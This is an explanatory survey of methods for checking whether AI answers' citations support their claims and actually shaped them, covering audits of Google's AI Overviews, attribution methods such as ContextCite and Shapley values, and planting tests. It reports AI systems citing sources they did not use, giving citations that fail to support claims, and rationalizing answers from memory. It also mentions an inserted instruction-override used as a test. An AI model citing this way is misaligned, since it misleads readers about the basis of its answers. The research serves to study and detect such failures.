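A cheaper option is an entailment classifier, a small model that does only this task. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) describes a classifier that takes the document as premise and the statement as hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if not. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used a public classifier called HallOumi to audit Google's overviews on health questions. HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 sampled statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it missed support that the coders had found.

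When researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the total. The coders found support for 67 of the 100 statements, and HallOumi accepted 51 of those (76.1%). It also accepted 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept a share of

0.761p + 0.091(1 − p).

In the full audit it accepted 47.1%, and solving for p gives 56.7%, the estimate Agnoli and colleagues report. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the error rates come from only 100 statements.

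General language models can also judge support. A call costs cents, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), which measured the cost of a related task, verifying references. More expensive models don't seem to do much better. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defined it as infinite. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that were accepted. The differences were within the margin of error, although the most expensive model cost nearly 50 times as much as the cheapest.

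Judges with similar F1 scores differed in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. Leung and colleagues stress this difference because developers also use such judges to train models, and a lenient judge rewards a model for citing badly.

These judges are more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small OpenAI model's classifications of citation failures closely matched those of the majority of three human annotators (kappa 0.79 to 0.88). In *L-MARS* (2025), a test of a legal research system, two language models from different companies judged the same citations. They agreed fairly well (kappa 0.68), but models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and a blinded human check fell below the standard the researchers had set in advance.

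### Audits of systems in use

In the largest recent audit of AI assistants' news answers, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in the summer of 2025 for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC. The journalists came from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, and the assistants were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives rates of 31% for serious sourcing problems and 20% for major accuracy errors. These rates count whole answers, so one bad citation among several good ones may be enough to put an answer in the 31%.

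Three audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews and found very different rates of unsupported content. Xu and colleagues collected overviews for trending searches in March and April. The cited pages contradicted, or conflicted on, 4.1% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%. The researchers could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% total would fall to about 5.3%. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit in which Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, used a newer version of its classifier on difficult factual questions. Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September.

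| Audit | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Judge | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every page the overview cites | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% of 98,020 |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Only the passages the overview links to | HallOumi++ | 67% of 4,876 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | The pages cited for that statement | HallOumi | 57% of 12,175, corrected |

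Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. That is a fair test of whether its sources support the overview, but it is easier to pass than a reader's check of the nearest link. The choice of questions also matters. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, but they had only 74 health overviews, all for trending searches.

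The health audit also shows how much a precision-like rate can leave out. Google attached no source to 4,996 factual statements. If these count as failures, as they would for Liu and colleagues, recall falls to about 40%, excluding statements whose cited pages the researchers could not fully read.

Deep-research systems are search agents that write long reports with links. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using an agent they configured themselves, and had a language model judge each claim against its source. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. But the share of claims that the sources supported ranged from 24% for an open-source model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The study probably lowered these figures by treating a link as covering earlier sentences too and by counting uncertain cases as failures.

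When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the cited sources supported the claims less often. The rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages as the amount of material grows.

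Audits of commercial products have produced both similar and higher figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's Deep Research reached 78% and Claude with search reached 94%. All these rates apply to particular model versions, and later versions may do better or worse.

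### What the check misses

A support check catches answers that contradict their own sources. A New York Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes an AI overview stating that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among the inductees.

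The check is less reliable when a citation follows a fragment. To judge the citation after "tallest" in the penguin example, a checker has to reconstruct the claim from the question and the rest of the answer. One checker may read it as the tallest penguin alive today and another as the tallest that ever lived, and the cited page may support only one of these claims.

A citation can also pass without supporting anything new. Suppose someone asks why the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932, charged a toll. The system replies that the bridge, "which opened in 1932", charged a toll to repay its construction loans, and puts its only link after the date. The page confirms the date, so precision is 100%, but the user already knew the date, and the reason for the toll has no source. Recall would reveal the problem only if the checker splits the sentence into separate claims.

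Correct answers often cite sources that don't support everything they say. In Oumi's audit, 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Accuracy can also improve while sourcing gets worse. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across two versions of Google's model, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Times article gives the last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 questions. Among the correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

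Sometimes the source itself is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself in first place. A day later, Google's overview ranked Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. The blog post fully supported the claim, so the citation was correct.

Misleading sources are a problem in politics too. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 chatbot answers about elections, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. However, Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots tested by NPR and NewsGuard mostly debunked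 falsehoods spread by foreign governments, although the summaries above search results did worse.

### Whether verifiability is enough

Someone could accept all this and still think a support check is enough. Liu and colleagues take the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, which requires sources that fully support its statements. Its readers don't need to know whether an editor read the source first or wrote from memory and looked for a reference later. Similarly, someone who opens a reliable page and finds the year 1932 has a good reason to believe it, however the model arrived at it. Liu and colleagues add that it is hard to judge whether all but the simplest claims are true, while a source lets readers draw their own conclusions. The check also works on any company's product, without access to the model.

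This argument seems right for a reader who wants one fact and will open the page, to the extent that the page is reliable. But Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely check Google's overviews against their sources and that they trust language models more when the answers include citations. For readers who don't click, the link serves mainly as a sign that the system consulted the page, and a support check doesn't test whether it did.

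Even a reader who clicks on the citation learns less if the model chose its answer before its source. The overview that the Times examined said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the right year was 1986. Suppose that 18 of 20 available pages give 1986 and two give 1987. A model that summarises all 20 will probably answer 1986. But a model that recalls 1987 from its weights and then looks for a page that agrees will find one. The cited page will support the claim, and the reader won't see the 18 pages that contradict it.

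Even when sources support some of an answer's claims, the rest may be unsound. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the health overviews against criteria written by physicians. The grades had almost no relationship with the share of supported statements. Overviews without any sources earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2%. The model may write mainly from its weights and find matching pages afterwards, or the pages themselves may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right and suggest comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval.

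The cause of an error also matters to anyone who has to correct it. One page cited for the Marley museum, a Wikipedia article, gave both 1986 and 1987. Correcting the article might correct the answer if the model took the wrong year from there, but it might change nothing if the year came from the model's weights.

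## Testing whether a document changed the answer

An engineer who can run the system can remove a page from the prompt and measure the answer's probability again. If removing the Wikipedia article sharply lowers the probability of the answer "1987" for the Marley museum, the model was relying on the article. Versions of this experiment differ in what they remove, how many times they run the model and how they score overlapping documents.

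Most of the difficulty in these tests comes from documents that contain the same information. Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the prompt contains documents A and B, which both give the year. The model answers "1932" with probability 0.9 if the prompt includes A, B or both, and 0.2 if it includes neither.

### Removing one document at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, gives each document the score

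f(all documents) − f(all documents except this one),

where f is the probability of the original answer when the model reads only the documents listed. The model doesn't have to write a new answer each time. The software appends the original answer to the shortened prompt and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. This takes one run per document plus one with the full prompt, so five documents need six runs. Someone who can't see the probabilities has to generate many answers for each prompt and count them, which costs far more.

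In the example, removing A leaves B in the prompt, so A's score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B's score is also 0, although removing both documents would lower the probability by 0.7. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that if someone takes such zeros to mean that both documents are worthless and drops them, everything the two contributed is lost.

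A score of zero doesn't show that the model ignored A, either. An engineer who notices that A and B overlap can remove both together, but ten documents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and it may not be obvious which to try.

### Removing random halves of the prompt

Leave-one-out needs many more runs to find which sentence mattered than to find which document did, because it removes one sentence at a time. In TyDi QA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses only 32 runs, removing about half of the sentences in each.

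Their method, ContextCite, keeps or drops each sentence at random with equal chances and computes the probability p of the original answer. After 32 such runs, it converts the probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line usually fits log-odds better. ContextCite then fits the equation

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't, and so on for the other sentences. The weight w₁ is the first sentence's score.

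One example in the paper has 98 sentences, and 32 measurements can't normally determine 98 weights. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and found that few changed the answer's probability by a factor of two or more, but this test can miss sentences whose information is repeated elsewhere.

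Explaining the answer takes 32 runs, or about 32 times as much computation as generating it. The runs can be done in parallel, though, and the same shortened prompts can be used for every statement in the answer.

In the bridge example, with each document treated as one unit, the log-odds are −1.39 with neither document and 2.20 with either or both. The best-fitting line gives A and B a weight of 1.79 each, before the penalty reduces both slightly. ContextCite finds the two documents that leave-one-out missed because some of its random prompts omit both. But a straight line can't represent that the second document adds nothing. It predicts probabilities of 0.38 with neither document, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, while the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9.

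With more copies, the method can fail completely. If ten documents give the year, only one random prompt in 1,024 omits them all, so about 97% of the time none of the 32 prompts will. The log-odds then never change, and every weight is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few of the shortened prompts to check the fitted line's predictions, but here the check would probably not reveal the failure, because those prompts would also contain at least one copy.

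The ContextCite paper measures accuracy in two ways. The top-k drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random groups of sources. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights and two other methods. Both measures treat the effect of removal as the ground truth, so they can't show whether removal is a good test of what the model used.

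Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on cases where they knew which text had changed the model's reply. They inserted this text into articles themselves, for example as an order to ignore earlier instructions. ContextCite gave the inserted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. The result is strong, but the cases were easy because one passage was responsible and nothing else in the article duplicated it.

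### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. To apply it to documents, an engineer adds them to an empty prompt one at a time and records how much each raises the answer's probability. A document's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders of

f(documents before this one, plus this one) − f(documents before this one).

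If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, A adds nothing. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, list four conditions that only this rule meets:

- The scores add up to the total effect of the documents, which is 0.7 in the example.
- Two documents that always make the same difference get the same score.
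- A document that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If the total is a sum of parts, such as the value of several answers, a document's score is the sum of its scores for the parts.

Leave-one-out fails the first condition, since its scores for A and B add up to 0.

Exact Shapley values require the probability of the answer for every subset of the documents. That means 32 runs for five documents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

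A Shapley value is a share of the credit, not the effect of a single removal. A's value is 0.35, but removing A changes the probability by 0 if B is present and by 0.7 if B is absent. The value also depends on how many copies of the text exist. If a third site republishes it, each document's value falls to 0.23, even if the model uses A exactly as before. If B's publisher owns the third site, that publisher's share of the credit rises from a half to two thirds.

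Much of the work on Shapley values is about payment, and a rule can divide money fairly without describing how the model produced the answer. Patel and colleagues want search companies to pay the sites they draw on. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to divide royalties among the owners of training data.

### Cheaper estimates

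Computation is usually reduced by running the model on only some of the subsets. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) use at most ten runs per document, or 100 for ten documents. They fit a regression to each of many different selections from these runs and average the resulting estimates of the Shapley values. The averages were closer to the exact values than the estimates from a single regression.

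They used these estimates to check whether the model used the retriever's top-ranked document. The model largely ignored that document in 16.0% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the models and the questions. The higher figures are hard to interpret because the comparison uses the ranks of the effects rather than their sizes. If all ten documents had effects near zero, perhaps because the model could answer without them or because the documents overlapped, ranking them by effect would produce mostly noise. The retriever's top-ranked document would fall outside the few with the largest estimated effects about two thirds of the time by chance.

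Studies have produced conflicting results on whether Shapley estimates are more accurate than ContextCite. Randl and colleagues found them much better at predicting the effects of removing text, and attribute this to scoring each token of the answer separately. The ContextCite paper found the opposite in a comparison with Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values by regression. The studies used different measures. Randl and colleagues also tested the methods on five short passages per question, so ContextCite could not benefit from its main strength, finding a few relevant sentences among many.

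Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the number of subsets by grouping documents with similar text. Their method, Cluster Shapley, treats each group as one document and divides its value equally among the members. A and B would form one group worth 0.7, and each would get 0.35 after two runs instead of four. Eight documents in four groups would need 16 runs instead of 256. However, similar texts can differ in an important detail. A page with the year 1932 and a near-copy with the misprint 1923 would probably be grouped together and get equal credit.

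In tests on Amazon product reviews, Cluster Shapley needed significantly fewer runs than standard sampling methods to reach a given accuracy. The researchers also tried two simple rules that a company might prefer. Dividing the value equally among all the reviews gave an average error of more than 150% compared with exact Shapley values, and dividing it according to relevance to the query gave an average error of more than 30%.

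Patel and colleagues avoid removal altogether. In their method, MaxShapley, a separate language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is then

w₁ × (best support for point 1) + w₂ × (best support for point 2) + …

where the weights w express how much each point matters. Since only the best support counts, software can calculate exact Shapley values for this formula by sorting the scores. Suppose the answer has one key point, which A supports with a score of 0.9 and B with 0.5. They share the first 0.5 equally and A gets the remaining 0.4, so A receives 0.65 and B 0.25. If both score 1, each receives 0.5.

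Ten documents and four key points require 40 scoring calls, or fewer if one call covers several pairs. Patel and colleagues compare this with the full Shapley calculation, in which the model writes a new answer for each of the 1,024 subsets of the documents and another model grades each answer. Those grades can be erratic. Two answers that meant the same to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

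On 100 questions from the MuSiQUE dataset, each with six candidate documents, MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the full calculation. The Jaccard index between its top-ranked documents and those people had marked as relevant was 0.88. This index is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so a method that picks one of two relevant documents and one irrelevant document scores 1/3.

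The figure shows that MaxShapley is good at finding relevant documents, but not that the model used them. The method never runs the answering model without a document, so a page that states the fact will receive credit even if the model ignored it. This makes MaxShapley closer to a support check than to a causal test, although it divides credit more carefully than a list of citations does.

The cheapest way to estimate the effect of removal uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens independently of one another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, in 2025. It scores a document as

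θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + …

with one term for each head. Here a₁ is the total weight that the first head gives to the document's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θ₁ expresses how useful that head is for predicting the effect of a removal.

AT2 learns the coefficients once for each model, from 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs in all. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. In tests on 400 examples from each dataset, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a new regression to many removals for every answer. A plain average of the attention weights did much worse for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini.

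But attention weights capture only the separate effects of tokens, not their interactions. If the model copies "1932" mainly from A, AT2 may score A high and B low, even though removing A would change nothing. A model may also attend to evidence for an answer it nearly gave. If a third document dated the opening to 1923, its tokens could receive a lot of attention and a high score, even though the model answered "1932".

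### When the model already knows the fact

Now suppose the model learned the bridge's opening year in training and answers "1932" with probability 0.9 whatever it reads. Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 each. The log-odds are 2.20 in every run, so ContextCite's weights are 0. Adding a document never changes the probability, so the Shapley values are 0 too. MaxShapley still gives each document 0.5, because both support the answer, and AT2's scores depend on where the model's attention goes.

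Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B scores of zero whether the model needed at least one of them or neither. A run without any documents distinguishes these cases, because the probability falls to 0.2 if the model needed one and stays at 0.9 if it needed neither. A report of leave-one-out scores should always include this one extra run.

If the answer still has a probability of 0.9 without the documents, the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have used the documents when it had them. This is a case of overdetermination, where either source could have been enough to produce the answer.

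### Documents that work together

Documents can also depend on each other. Suppose someone asks which river flows through Shakespeare's birthplace. Document A names the town and document B names the town's river. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if it reads both documents, and 0.2 if it reads one or neither. Removing either document lowers the probability by 0.7, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0.7. The scores add up to 1.4, twice the documents' joint effect.

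| Method | Runs for ten documents | A and B state the same fact | A and B each give half the answer | The model knows the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0 each | 0.7 each | 0 each |
| ContextCite, in log-odds | 32 | 1.79 each | 1.79 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 1,024 | 0.35 each | 0.35 each | 0 each |

ContextCite and Shapley values give documents A and B the same scores whether either one is enough to produce the answer or both are needed, even though the two cases call for different action. If A contains an error, deleting it alone usually stops the model from giving the answer when both documents are needed, but has no effect on the answer when B is enough.

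The missing information is the interaction between the documents,

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

The interaction between the two documents is −0.7 for the duplicates and +0.7 for the two halves. A list with one score per document omits this interaction, but an engineer can often estimate it from the runs already done for ContextCite or the Shapley calculation, since both test the model on different combinations of documents.

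### What deletion does to the prompt

Removing text can change the meaning of the text that remains. The ContextCite paper gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. If the model then stops giving an answer about Charlie's trips, the second sentence will get the credit for information in the third.

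A prompt with half its sentences missing is unlike most of the text a model learned from. The answer may become less likely because the passage no longer makes sense, rather than because a particular fact is missing. Removing whole documents disrupts the text less, but it still changes the positions of the remaining documents. Filler text of the same length would keep them in place but may also affect the answer.

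AT2's training leaves the text in place and prevents the model from attending to the excluded tokens, so the other tokens keep their positions. This doesn't solve the problem with "He", because the model still can't see the name it refers to.

Keeping the original answer fixed can also hide a document's indirect influence. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To test the second sentence, the software removes the document but leaves the first sentence in place. The model can still work out the man's age from the first sentence, so the document appears to have no influence on the second. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite misses such indirect effects. An engineer can find them by testing both sentences together or by having the model write the whole answer again without the document.

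### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

Removing a document shows whether an answer depends on it, but not how the model chose its citations. To test that choice directly, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words of an answer into another document, ran the model again and checked whether it now cited that document for the same statement.

The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. It received questions from Natural Questions and five documents for each. The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and the researchers reasoned that a bare phrase without any facts around it gives no grounds for a citation. They tried three kinds of document:

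| Document that received the words | Cases at the start | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the cases in which the original statement reappeared after the prompt was changed. The changed prompt sometimes led to a different answer, so this happened in only 63% to 70% of cases. For random documents, it happened in 936 of 1,344. At the same rates, the 57% would be based on roughly 440 to 490 cases and the 55% on 520 to 580.

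The paper's summary describes the highest figure as "up to 57% of the citations", but it is more precisely the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation. This doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, because in ordinary use nobody copies the answer's words into the wrong document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with open weights. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about the actor. The researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

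Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, because a model might cite the altered document even without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(cites the document, with the words) − P(cites the document, without them).

When the words go into a document that the model has read but not cited for the claim, the second rate is 0. Taking the words out restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because the software always picks the most probable token. Random documents need a separate measurement because they weren't in the original prompt. Across all models and datasets, the models cited random documents without planted words in 17 of 7,625 cases.

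The control makes a large difference for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a document somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%) with the planted words, and in all 69 without them. Without the control, the 84% could be mistaken for a large effect of the planted words. Wallat and colleagues looked for a citation on the same statement, so this mistake probably doesn't explain their 55%.

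For relevant documents that the model had not cited, Khan and Bhuyan report these results:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Citations that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) |

The low rate for RAGTruth could come from its web text or its longer answers, and the researchers can't tell which. Either way, the same model can have a different rate on another dataset.

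### Why the two studies found different rates

On Natural Questions, which both studies used, the rates for random documents are close, at 12% and 10.8%. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57%, while Khan and Bhuyan found 14.0%. The missing control can't explain this gap, because its rate would have been 0 in Khan and Bhuyan's version of the test.

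Part of the gap comes from which cases the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. They argue that a reappearing phrase doesn't show that the planting worked, because the four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. But if Wallat and colleagues had divided by all 702 cases, their rate would still have been 36% to 40%, assuming every moved citation was among the cases they counted.

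The citation rules probably matter more. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so the planted document could be cited alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted document had to replace the original to be cited.

The models differ too. Command R+ predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite before writing the answer, so the relevant documents it left uncited may already have been close to being cited. The planted text also differed, since Khan and Bhuyan always used the four consecutive words with the most letters. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

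### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

None of the three agents did detectably better than the original model. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, which is consistent with chance. R-Search had higher rates than the original on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%) was statistically significant.

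The study could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points. It would probably have detected an agent that cut the rate on Natural Questions from 14% to 7%, but not one that cut it to 12%. The agents also couldn't search as they usually do and had to answer from five passages that someone else had chosen, so the study would have missed any effect that appears only when they do their own searching. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so it was tested on a different selection of answers.

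Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward has no term for citations. An agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalising a model when its citation moves. This might work, but they always plant the words at the end of the passage, so a model trained on such cases could learn to discount the last few words of a passage without becoming more faithful elsewhere.

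### What a moved citation proves

Both studies treat a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan conclude from the Batman example that the model cited "a source it did not use". They are very likely right about the plot summary, which didn't contain the answer until they altered it.

The example shows less clearly whether the original citation, to the passage on Heath Ledger, was faithful. The model may have read the actor's name there and then chosen its citation by looking for matching words. If so, the citation was faithful, because the passage helped produce the claim. The planted words changed which passage the model cited, but the answer could have come from the same passage both times.

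Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible reading, that once the claim's words are in a passage, a model that cites it is simply following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

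A citation may be unfaithful even if it stays in place during the planting test. A model could recall the answer from memory and then cite a passage whose meaning supports it, ignoring stray phrases. It would pass the test every time, although no document had contributed to the answer.

The test does show that some citations depend on matching words, which makes them weak evidence of where an answer came from. To find out whether the passage about Ledger contributed, an engineer would have to remove it and any other passage that names the actor in the role. If the probability of the answer fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the model had been relying on those passages, regardless of how it chose its citation. If the probability stayed at 0.9, the model could produce the answer without them, and the name could have come from its weights.

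## Finding what came from the model's memory and its training data

If a model still names Heath Ledger without the passages, engineers don't yet know whether it relied on memory when it could read them, or which training documents put the name into its weights. They investigate the first question by changing what the model can read and the second by examining the training data.

### Asking without documents

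A closed-book test asks the model the question without documents or a search tool. A right answer shows that the model can answer from its weights, or that it guessed well, but not that it relied on its weights when it had documents to read. A wrong answer suggests that the model needed outside information, but memory may still have supplied part of the answer, such as the town when the question asks which river runs through Shakespeare's birthplace.

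The number of attempts also affects the result. *SearchArt* (2026) uses the test to filter training questions for search agents, giving priority to those that a model without search gets wrong in every one of several attempts. A model that gives the right answer one time in ten will fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time, so many questions the model partly knows pass such a filter. The common measure pass@4 can instead overstate what a model knows, because it counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. The same model would manage that 34% of the time.

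*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) applied the closed-book test to BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that give a chain of clues to something obscure and are supposed to require long browsing. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of them (pass@4) without tools. Across six models and four benchmarks, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. One benchmark tests expert knowledge more than search, so the average somewhat overstates how well the models do on search benchmarks without searching.

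Search tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score on BrowseComp by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. The final scores are close, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro got far more of its score from searching.

### Contradicting the known answer

A knowledge-conflict test gives the model documents that contradict an answer it learned in training. Abbas and colleagues' substitution test, for example, plants a false value in the passages.

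Planting an altered fact in the passages can detect reading that a removal test misses. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines the influence of a piece of information by removal, comparing the model's answer with four new answers given without it. Under that definition, information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence. But if the model switches from "1932" to a planted "1934", it is reading the passages, even if removing them would not have changed its original answer.

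The original run contained no such conflict, so the result may not apply to it. The result probably also depends on the false value. A model might follow a document that dates the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1934 but not one that dates it to 1832, when nobody could have built such a bridge. The second result would mostly measure how implausible the edit was. An engineer should therefore try several values and report how often the model follows each. Du and colleagues, cited in *LiveBrowseComp*, found that models tend to rely on their prior knowledge even when the context contains evidence.

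### Removing the evidence but leaving search on

An evidence-blocking test lets an agent search as usual but removes the pages that support the right answer. *LiveBrowseComp* ran this test on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library in which annotators have labelled the useful documents for each question. With those documents removed, the index held only irrelevant pages and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The table gives pass@4 in percent.

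| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The researchers conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, a pattern they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. They argue that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches find no support for it.

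The instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt, which most of the models received, told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that could recall the right answer but found no evidence for it may have followed that instruction and given no answer, or a different one.

It can also be reasonable for an agent to drop a guess that a search fails to confirm, since the agent cannot detect that someone removed the pages. Suppose the guess has a 30% chance of being right, and a search finds support 90% of the time if the guess is right and never if it is wrong. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the guess is right falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%.

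The safest conclusion is that a search agent rarely reaches the right answer unless the index contains evidence for it. Most of its right answers in ordinary use therefore depend on documents under the but-for test, even when the model could have answered without tools. The model's memory may still play a large part in choosing what to search for.

### Where an agent's queries come from

To measure that role, the researchers classified a query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

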